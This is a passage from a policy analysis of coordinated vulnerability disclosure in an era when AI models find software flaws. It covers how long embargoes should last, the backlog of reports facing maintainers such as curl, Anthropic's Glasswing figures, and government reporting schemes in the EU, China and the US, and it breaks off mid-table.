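At RAND's rediscovery rate, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 prevents about one flaw in a hundred from being rediscovered while it is still secret. If the median time to rediscovery is 60 days, the same cut prevents this for more than one flaw in three, and more than half of flaws are rediscovered before a 90-day embargo ends.

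A constant rate fits neither study's data well. RAND's first-year figure would imply 56% after 14 years, well above the 40% observed. For Android, Herr and colleagues found that 20% of flaws had a second discoverer within 90 days, but only slightly more than 21% within 120. Some flaws are probably easy to find and others obscure, so a second discovery comes early or not at all. An annual average can therefore greatly understate the risk during an embargo. The 90-day figure for Android, which predates modern AI, was almost four times what the table gives for a rate of 20% a year.

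The 60-day median is only an assumption. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. In *Documentation*, a May 2026 message to the Linux kernel's mailing list, a developer said that about one duplicate report a day had arrived over the previous week. The developer had also asked a model running on a local computer to look for a certain class of bug, and without any hint it found one that had just become public. Under the current Linux kernel documentation, reporters should treat any flaw they found with AI as public, because several researchers often find such flaws on the same day. If the median were one day, even a seven-day embargo would fail 99% of the time. But the developer did not say how many reports arrived without a duplicate, so the rediscovery rate cannot be calculated from the message.

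Rediscovery can also come in bursts. PHP's developers mention no outside report of their critical flaw for well over a year after they first noticed it, and then three within two weeks. Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only weeks earlier. If a new model makes a flaw findable for everyone with access, assuming a constant rate of rediscovery overstates the risk before the release and understates it afterwards.

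The length of an embargo could therefore depend on which model found the flaw. If only a few organisations can run that model, the flaw may stay secret until open-weight models can find it too. If anyone can download the model, attackers may already know of the flaw. None of the three companies' policies makes this distinction.

Not everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker. OpenAI and Wiz, for example, both reported their findings to PHP. If one rediscoverer in ten is hostile and the median time to rediscovery is 60 days, there is a 10% chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 90 days and a 3% chance within 30.

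### When a shorter deadline helps

A 30-day deadline protects users only if it makes vendors fix flaws faster. The next table shows the average number of days on which an attacker knows of a flaw and no fix exists, for a vendor whose median time to fix a flaw is now 60 days. The table keeps that median and assumes that attackers learn of a flaw as soon as the finder publishes it.

| | One rediscoverer in ten is an attacker | Every rediscoverer is an attacker |
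|---|---|---|
| 90-day deadline, fix on day 60 | 2.0 days | 16.7 days |
| 30-day deadline, vendor speeds up and fixes on day 30 | 0.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 30-day deadline, fix still on day 60 | 30.5 days | 34.6 days |

If the vendor meets the shorter deadline, exposure falls by about three quarters. If the vendor misses it, exposure rises about fifteenfold in the left-hand column and still doubles in the right-hand one, where every rediscoverer is an attacker. For the shorter deadline to reduce average exposure across many such vendors, about 95% of them would have to speed up in the left-hand case and about 60% in the right-hand case.

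These figures make short deadlines look somewhat worse than they are. Publication warns defenders too, and they can often switch off the affected feature or block the attack while they wait for a patch. Attackers also ignore most published flaws. The calculation omits the patch gap, which adds exposure in every row. Still, it shows that even a high rate of rediscovery does not justify a 30-day deadline without evidence that most vendors can meet it.

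The PHP maintainers released their fix for the flaw 71 days after Calif's report. A 60-day deadline would have made the flaw public on 10 October, 11 days before the fix, and a 30-day deadline on 10 September, 41 days before. The team had left the problem unresolved since 2024, so a shorter deadline might have hurried them. But according to the PHP Foundation, the flaw became the top priority for all its security staff on the day of the report, and they eventually worked through weekends. Even so, the fix proved incomplete. Anthropic's policy would have let the company allow extra time for such a complex repair.

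Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports before settling on the schedule. Their main worry, according to Silvanovich, was that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also expected engineers to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse flaws that had no deadline. Some vendors might conclude that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Vendors have an interest in longer deadlines, but Project Zero took their objections seriously enough to delay the 30-day rule until 2028.

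Anthropic is giving maintainers about six weeks' notice. It hopes to make up for the short notice by including a proposed patch with its reports where possible, and by agreeing on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many findings. A proposed patch saves time when the error is local and the correction is obvious. It would have helped less with PHP, where the hard part was choosing among fixes that each broke something.

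### Flaws that take longer to fix

Some flaws will remain unfixed after 30 days, however quickly someone writes the patch. A manufacturer cannot rewire a processor it has already sold. Project Zero gave extra time for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, and says it will continue to make rare exceptions. Anthropic promises to agree on a separate schedule for software that is hard to deploy, such as in critical infrastructure. The operator of a power station or chemical plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown before installing a patch.

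Anthropic makes the same promise for flaws in a specification or an RFC, a document that defines an internet standard. If a standard is wrong, the makers of many products have to change them without stopping the products from communicating with each other. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found such a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recalls helping him gather the companies that had to act. Their patches did not immediately reveal the flaw, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public, but a security firm accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. Disguising a fix would probably gain less time today because AI can compare the old code with the new.

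An exception gives the vendor more time but does not stop attackers from finding the flaw. Silvanovich therefore wants all vendors, including hardware makers, to plan how they would protect users if someone published a serious flaw tomorrow. One option, temporarily disabling the faulty code, may work for an optional feature of a web server, but a hospital cannot switch off the part of an infusion pump that controls the dose.

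### Is secrecy still worth the trouble?

Valsorda thinks the old bargain mostly no longer holds. Maintainers can run a model themselves, so an outsider's insight is no longer scarce, and attackers can run one too, so the outsider's silence protects less. He thinks the hard part is now deciding which of the many possible flaws are real, and that a stranger's report helps little with that. He concedes that not everyone can run the best models yet, but expects open models to catch up within one to three months. The AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, which would make embargoes more useful than he suggests, at least for flaws that only the strongest closed models can find.

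Keeping a flaw secret also makes work harder for the maintainers who have to fix it. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, points out that maintainers working under an embargo cannot use their public code repository, their usual automated tests or reviews from the wider community. They also have to remember who knows what about several flaws at once, often as unpaid volunteers. Bressers would like other projects to follow curl and handle less serious flaws in public. He admits that his argument is speculation based on experience and that the change will create new problems, especially at first.

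The Linux kernel project has settled on partial secrecy (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*). Someone who finds a flaw with AI posts the fix openly, where automated systems and other developers can test it, but leaves out how to exploit the flaw. They send the reproducer, the code or steps that trigger the bug, only to the maintainers. For flaws kept private, the usual limit is seven days.

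Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. Shortly after Copy Fail became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes for it were insufficient. He publicly posted a further patch but explained its importance only to a closed list of Linux security engineers. Someone else noticed the patch, worked out its importance and made that public. The kernel's method gets a fix out quickly, but attackers who watch the code can start work before users have an update to install.

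Red Hat, which packages and sells Linux, defends the older approach. Writing for the company in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed in finding and exploiting flaws does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), a Spanish article with the same title, explains that specialists still have to confirm a flaw, judge its real impact, write a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves, and that the people involved have to trust each other to coordinate. Distributors like Red Hat benefit from embargoes because they receive fixes early, but their customers also benefit because they can install a tested update on the day of the announcement. This argument is strongest for the last few days before a release, and it does not justify months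 of secrecy while nobody is writing a fix.

Keeping a flaw secret for even a few days can be hard. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes a case in November in which the author's employer, the security company Semgrep, used a day's notice of a serious flaw to prepare protections for its customers. Other companies published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue blames marketing departments that want to be first, a problem that existed long before AI.

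AI adds to the difficulty by making small leaks more revealing. Moussouris cites Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of Chainguard, who said his team used a leading model to find the PHP flaws in one night after a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. This casts doubt on Project Zero's practice of naming the affected product soon after it reports a flaw. Willis argued at the time that such a notice would not materially help attackers, but Lorenc's team apparently started with no more information than the notice would give.

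Moussouris adds that every new finder may leak the flaw, and that no embargo can include them all. Anyone given early notice may also leak it. For example, if 50 organisations each had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. OpenAI drew on the PHP case to develop a staged plan, summarised in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). Those who can confirm and fix the flaw learn of it first, followed by selected organisations that need time to prepare protections, then governments, and finally a wider group of distributors and operators. Each group receives only the details it needs, and the maintainers decide who is included. OpenAI is still asking maintainers and operators how long the secrecy should last.

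The parties to the PHP embargo had not agreed on what would end it early. Lorenc said he released Chainguard's fixed software because attackers were already using the flaws, and that his company follows embargoes unless it sees evidence of such attacks. The PHP Foundation said its team had found no working public exploit, and called the release a unilateral break of the embargo. The attempt that Amazon had recorded days earlier is weaker evidence than a working exploit. Red Hat has a simpler rule for leaks. It discloses a flaw immediately if information about it becomes public before the agreed date. An embargo agreement could state what evidence of an attack or a leak would bring the release forward, and who would decide.

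## Who checks and fixes the flaws that machines find?

An embargo protects users only if somebody uses the time to confirm the flaw and write a fix. People still do most of that work, while AI has made finding flaws very cheap. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, quotes an estimate by Contrast Security in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, before any fixes. Contrast Security sells security tools, and the half hour is an assumption. But even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost 40 times as much as the scan.

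### Counting Project Glasswing's results

Project Glasswing's partners searched their own software and found the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic announced in May. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and began reporting flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings from this second effort, of which 7,349 were public and 217 marked fixed. Patrick Garrity, who wrote it, calls the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and may gain from casting doubt on other sources, but anyone can compare its figures with those on Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

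| Count on 2 November 2026 | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that the models produced, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms had examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real, including already known flaws and ones the maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 sent after outside review and 3,225 sent directly |
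| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which the maintainer had responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which the maintainer had since released a fix |

No outside firm had reviewed 83% of the 37,966 findings, so most of them are unchecked suspicions. Comparing all the findings with the number of fixes is unfair to maintainers, who cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

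The 7,349 "public" findings are entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, and most of them reveal little. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not altered them. Anthropic names the affected project only when the disclosure period ends. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger also contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, which leaves 5,276 separate findings.

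The 217 fixes also come from the ledger, although Anthropic's dashboard shows 629. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. He suspected careless record-keeping. Another possibility is that Anthropic marks a ledger entry as fixed only when it reveals the details, usually weeks after the patch. Garrity's finding that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November is therefore weak evidence that repairs had stalled, and the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over the same period.

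Even 629 may be too low. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that some maintainers release a fix without a public advisory, so Anthropic has to search for the patch with Claude. Garrity traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, although one finding can lead to more than one CVE. None of these counts measures how many users installed the fixes.

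The backlog is large on any of these counts. By Anthropic's figures, 4,458 reported flaws had no known fix in November. At the autumn's rate of about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported no more. But Anthropic's total of reported flaws had more than tripled since 22 May, when it was 1,596, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

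### How accurate are the reports?

Anthropic reports a true positive rate of 94.2%, which is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed. This is good evidence that its models seldom invent bugs, but weaker evidence that the bugs matter, because the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It also excludes findings that no firm reviewed, and 63% of reports went directly to maintainers without outside review.

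The models are less reliable at rating severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. In September, Garrity looked at ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

The result is better in Anthropic's November dashboard, where the outside firms chose exactly the same severity as Claude for 88% of 1,868 findings. However, this figure covers only findings in the ledger. Anthropic prioritizes reporting serious flaws, so the ledger probably leaves out many findings that the firms downgraded.

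Anthropic acknowledges that people are now the bottleneck. In May it said several maintainers were severely short of capacity and some had asked it to slow down. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic was also short of reviewers. By October it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

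Anthropic's OSS Scanner saves time by skipping human review for projects that volunteer, which leaves maintainers to do the checking that Anthropic's outside firms would otherwise do. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid.

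Some maintainers prefer to receive findings in bulk, without waiting for each one to be validated. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings this way. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in a single Firefox release. Unlike Mozilla, however, many open-source projects have no paid engineers.

### curl's experience

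In 2025, a team of seven experienced maintainers assessed the three or four security reports that the curl project received each week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Many AI-generated reports from that time were worthless. One in Stenberg's slides described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. On 1 February 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws.

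The reports soon returned, but most now described real problems. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that false AI reports have been practically gone since the spring, and that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months. In his weekly newsletter of 24 October 2026, he describes about ten new reports a day, roughly 20 times the 2025 rate.

Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones because a maintainer cannot dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg says assessing each issue takes hours or days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Even at two hours per report, ten reports a day would take 20 hours to assess.

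curl joined OSS Scanner after Anthropic found a high-severity flaw in its code. On 5 November the service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once, having rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdict:

| curl's assessment | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug with no security impact worth treating as a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
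| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Earlier in the year, only about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received had been ordinary bugs. Stenberg also says duplicates are a problem, because several people run the same tools, but he doesn't say how common they are.

Of the 45 findings in this batch, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the 94.2% true positive rate that Anthropic reports. Garrity used an early count from the batch to question that rate, but the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a vulnerability. The result may also look worse than it would have a few months earlier, because curl had recently raised its threshold for low-severity flaws. The batch is poor evidence about the service's more serious findings because it contained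 none. Eleven of the bugs were still unaddressed two weeks later, and Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

Since 26 October, the curl team has tried to spread the work by handling low- and medium-severity reports in public. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in the last few years fell below high severity. Each new report gets a public label showing that it awaits assessment, and anyone can argue for or against treating it as a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). Stenberg expects each report to take as much work as before, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. The gain depends on whether enough outsiders help. Stenberg wrote in his 14 November newsletter that the project still had 18 CVEs waiting for its next release.

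### Too many entries in the public records

curl's maintainers considered dismissing all low-severity flaws. They decided against it because the CVE programme has an appeals process, so somebody else could assign a number to a flaw that curl had refused to list. Every new entry also makes work for the organisations that use the software, which have to decide whether it affects them.

Many companies rely on the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores and other analysis to CVE entries. CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, mostly before AI could find many flaws. Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) reports that NIST, the agency that runs the database, acknowledged in April 2026 that it could no longer keep pace and was moving to prioritize the entries that seem riskiest. A company that sorts its patches by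 NVD score may therefore have to assess more flaws itself or buy the analysis from a firm such as Rapid7 or VulnCheck. Those firms stand to gain from the cutback, though the growth in CVEs is real.

Cisco has reduced the number of CVE entries it produces by grouping related flaws that stem from the same type of coding error under one "umbrella" CVE, which takes the severity of its worst flaw. It publishes twice a month and gives less priority to individual advisories for low-risk flaws. Grouping saves work for customers who would install one update for the whole group anyway, but it is less helpful to customers who cannot update yet and need to know which flaws affect the features they use.

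The change conflicts with non-binding official guidance issued the same month. On 15 July, CISA, the US National Security Agency and their partners in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands advised software makers to assign a CVE even to flaws they find themselves. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on disclosure policy from disclose.io, the guidance also says vendors should publish a way to report flaws, acknowledge each report within two or three business days, and stop using confidentiality terms that would prevent a researcher from ever publishing. They should also offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise that protects those who meet stated conditions from legal action.

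A good reason to list flaws found internally is that customers who do not know an update fixes a security problem may put off installing it while attackers study the patch. This reason is much weaker for the flaws AI models report to curl that appear only under odd combinations of settings, which Stenberg thinks nobody is likely to use. Numbering all of these flaws would take attention from the urgent entries.

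The guidance and Cisco's policy would be easier to reconcile if an umbrella CVE listed each flaw it covers, the component affected, and a way to protect systems that cannot yet be updated. Customers could then act on one entry without losing the details. Cisco would do most of the work, since its staff already have to analyse each flaw to fix it.

### What should a report contain?

Maintainers could refuse to treat a report as a vulnerability unless the sender shows that an attacker can reach the faulty code in realistic use. Rapid7 similarly proposes that every flaw found with AI should come with guidance on reachability. A working exploit is the strongest proof. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that an engineer can verify a report that includes one right away. Anthropic already requires a working proof of concept from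 people who report flaws through its bug bounty.

Maintainers could screen reports better by asking the sender to name an existing application, or a documented way of using the software, that exposes the flaw. A program that triggers the bug is not enough, because AI now produces such programs easily and some of them misuse curl in ways that no real application would. This requirement would probably have kept many of the 36 ordinary bugs in Anthropic's batch from reaching a maintainer as security reports.

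Most of the work would fall on the finder, though maintainers would need to state which inputs they consider hostile. The finder's share is reasonable for a company that sends hundreds of reports, but an amateur might give up. Catanzaro, who develops software for the GNOME desktop, warns in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026) that people who face extra demands may stop looking for flaws or publish them elsewhere. Maintainers should therefore require a full proof only from bulk senders, and should still look at an incomplete report of a possibly critical flaw.

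Requiring a proposed fix with every report would save less time than it seems. Some of Anthropic's patches for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix. Catanzaro points out that overloaded volunteers also don't welcome having to review a stranger's patch. For curl, the slow step is deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability, and a patch does little to help with that.

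A finder with a good model can produce a patch with little effort, but the maintainer has to deal with the consequences if it is wrong. Finders should offer a patch where they can, with a test that fails before the change and passes after it. Requiring a patch, however, would encourage people to attach whatever the model produced.

### Who should limit the flow and pay for the work?

A sender of many reports could agree on a weekly limit with each project. According to *OSS Scanner* (2026), Anthropic lets projects pause the service and intends it for those that already keep up with verified serious reports. Yet curl received 45 findings in one email, and Stenberg spread them over several days himself to spare his team. curl similarly limits each code contributor to two open proposals at a time.

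The main drawback of a sending limit is that users stay exposed to flaws that the finder knows about but has not yet reported. A limit should therefore apply only to low- and medium-severity findings. The delay also wastes work. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. A limit would also cover only some of the reports a project receives, because nobody can negotiate a weekly rate with hundreds of strangers. At October's peak, curl received as many reports from the public in five days as Anthropic sent in its whole batch.

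Checks for duplicates are easier to require, at least within one company. In November, Anthropic's totals for reported and acknowledged flaws fell because it discovered that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, so maintainers had received the same flaw from Anthropic more than once. Before sending a report, Anthropic could check it against its other reports, the project's public bug list and the latest version of the code. This would take some computing time and could save a maintainer hours.

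When different finders report the same flaw, the duplication is harder to spot while both reports are secret. The security company AISLE, for example, found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it, according to VulnCheck. Until May, Glasswing's rules made such duplicates harder to avoid because partners had to keep their findings inside the programme (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's published hashes cannot reveal duplicates, because differently worded descriptions of the same flaw produce different hashes.

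Someone has to compare the actual reports. Maintainers do this now, but a shared clearinghouse, such as the US government's Gold Eagle, could do it for them. Its members or taxpayers would pay for it, and it would need strong protection because attackers would want its collection of unfixed flaws. curl's public list avoids that risk for minor flaws and lets finders check it before they report.

These rules reduce the work, but someone still has to do the rest. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations. Assuming an engineer costs $150,000 a year, the donations would pay for about 27 engineers for one year. By November, Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, again in credits, according to the technology site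 TNW (2026). Credits can help to sort reports and test patches, but they do not pay volunteers for the time they spend reviewing them.

AI companies could pay maintainers for their time in proportion to the number of reports the companies send. This would give the companies a reason to filter out trivial findings, though it might also lead them to report less. Companies that build products on free software should contribute too, since they benefit from the fixes whoever finds the flaws. The money should pay for checking and fixing flaws, because rewarding every report would encourage people to send more. New maintainers need time to learn a project's code, so payment would help most where experienced volunteers want to work more hours.

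Anthropic's business customers give some idea of how quickly paid staff can patch flaws. In the first three weeks after the company released a scanning tool for them, they used Claude to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

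## What must be reported to governments, and what may they do with it?

Governments want to hear about flaws and attacks so that they can warn others who use the same products. More and more laws therefore require manufacturers to report flaws and victims to report intrusions. But a flaw without a fix is also useful to a government that wants to break into computers, and a large collection of such flaws is worth stealing.

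### Europe's 24-hour duty

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, for example if an intruder could insert malicious code into its updates. The duty covers hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds that organisations supporting open-source projects must report to the extent that they take part in development.

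| Step | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning, within 24 hours of becoming aware | The countries where the product is available, if known | The same, and whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act |
| Notification, within 72 hours of becoming aware | The product, the general nature of the flaw and exploit, and what users can do | A first assessment of the incident, and what users can do |
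| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround: severity, impact, details of the fix and anything known about the attacker | Within a month of the notification: severity, impact, likely cause and countermeasures |

The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and to the national response team of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That team passes it on to its counterparts wherever the product is available. The manufacturer must also notify affected users, in a machine-readable format where appropriate. An automated defender could then act on the notice before anyone reads it.

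The PHP flaw shows how the timetable would work, assuming the duty applies to the PHP Foundation. The developers knew from August that an attack was possible, but they had nothing to report until they learned that one had happened. The Act counts a flaw as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it, so the attempt Amazon recorded before the release would probably not have required a report. If the Foundation first learned of a successful attack on 27 October, it would have owed an early warning by 28 October, a notification by 30 October and a final report by 4 November, two weeks after the fix.

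Manufacturers must report exploited flaws even in old products they no longer support. However, Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide, explains that they need not search those products for problems, because the duty depends on what they know. A company that monitors its products closely will therefore have more to report than one that does not, which is a disincentive to monitor. The Act reduces this disincentive slightly, since reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability. But the national teams also pass information to the authorities that enforce the Act, so a report may draw those authorities' attention to other failings.

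Even a willing manufacturer may struggle to establish the facts in a day. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State says many companies lack accurate lists of the software in their products (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates*). His company sells help with the Act, but the PHP case supports his claim, because a manufacturer that did not know its device contained PHP could not have known that the news concerned it.

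Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was running by mid-September. Little is public about how the reporting duty has worked since then. ENISA must analyse the reports for trends, but its first analysis is not due until September 2028. Typical exploits may be very different by then, so an earlier count of reports and late filings would be useful even without any technical detail.

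The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets a national team delay passing a report to its counterparts in exceptional cases, for example if the manufacturer expects a fix within 72 hours or if the report contains enough information to build an exploit. The Commission expected reports to contain that much information only rarely, such as when the faulty version of a program differs only slightly from a sound one.

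AI could make this exception much more common. Lorenc's team said it found the PHP flaws after hearing only that a PHP bug was coming, so even a brief report might be enough for someone with a good model to find the flaw. If national teams held back every report that carried this risk, defenders in other countries would lose most of the early warning. The regulation offers a better option: national teams can send the others only what they need to protect systems and share the rest once a fix exists.

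### China collects flaws before anyone exploits them

China's rule, in force since September 2021, requires reporting in many more cases. A company that provides network products there must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited or fixed it. The rule also bars people from giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

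In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), written for the US think tank Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso concluded that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, including part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. That is plausible, but the timing alone cannot prove it, because those hackers were also becoming more capable in other ways.

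Researchers in China are under pressure to report flaws to the state first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging tool used around the world, and reported it to the tool's maintainers. The ministry then suspended its security partnership with the company for six months for not reporting the flaw to the ministry promptly. The rule only encourages reports from those who find flaws in products they did not make, as Alibaba did, so the ministry apparently expected more than the text requires.

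The Chinese rule also affects disclosure outside China. Microsoft gives selected security companies early notice of its fixes so that they can prepare protections. In 2025 it stopped sending sample exploit code to those in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. The customers of these security companies may get weaker protection as a result, although most have no say in the rule.

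AI widens the difference between the European and Chinese reporting triggers. If manufacturers had reported every CVE published so far in 2026, governments would have received over 109,000 reports, against about 1,500 if they had reported only exploited flaws. Both figures are rough, since many of these flaws are in products that neither law covers. As AI finds more flaws, a government that collects all of them gets more that it could use in attacks, but also more reports than its staff can read.

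### America's reporting law is still waiting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to tell CISA within 72 hours if they suffer a substantial incident and within 24 hours if they pay a ransom, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The requirement is not yet in force because it depends on a detailed rule that CISA has not completed.

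Congress's timetable called for that rule by autumn 2025, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA missed that date and sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting review on 10 November.

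The biggest open question is whom the rule will cover. The proposed version would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Many of them already report to other regulators, and a small water utility under attack has few people to spare to fill in several forms about the same event. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the new rule to existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

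### Gold Eagle, the voluntary clearinghouse

The United States has moved faster on collecting reports of flaws. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, called for a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, and the White House (2026) launched it six weeks later as Gold Eagle. The Treasury hosts Gold Eagle and runs it with CISA and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Participation is voluntary for AI developers, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure.

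The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, helped build the platform that takes in findings for Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle checks whether each finding is real and removes duplicates. It then tells the software's maker through VINCE, which CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure. A senior official told The Record that a team of government and industry engineers decides what to fix first and works on the fixes.

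A clearinghouse can filter out duplicate reports, which maintainers now sort out themselves, and stop two companies from scanning the same code. But this works only if most of the organizations that find many flaws report through it, and Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure channels.

Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists what the government left unexplained at the launch, including who takes part, how the programme chooses software to test, and how long findings stay inside it. It is also unclear whether a software maker may warn its own customers about a flaw the programme found, or whether anyone has promised to write or install fixes. The method for ranking flaws is not public either, although CISA generally advises putting demonstrable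 risk first.

Experts told Geller (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the government's promises were overblown but the programme could help organisations prioritise. This seems fair. Sorting flaws does not help a hospital that cannot stop a machine to update it, but if the engineers write good fixes for volunteer projects, they would relieve the people who are now the bottleneck.

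By early December there seemed to be no public count of the flaws that Gold Eagle had received or helped to fix. Anthropic's dashboard has inconsistencies, but it gives outsiders much more to check. Monthly totals for reports, duplicates and released fixes would show whether the programme does more than pass on reports, without revealing anything about unfixed flaws.

Gold Eagle also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The act protects companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory penalties when they share information about threats and defences. The official who spoke to The Record said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Contracts could replace some of the protection, for example by keeping a submission confidential, but a contract between participants cannot remove an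 outsider's right to sue them.

### Warn the defenders or use the flaw?

These schemes give governments very different material.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Unfixed flaws that attackers may not know |
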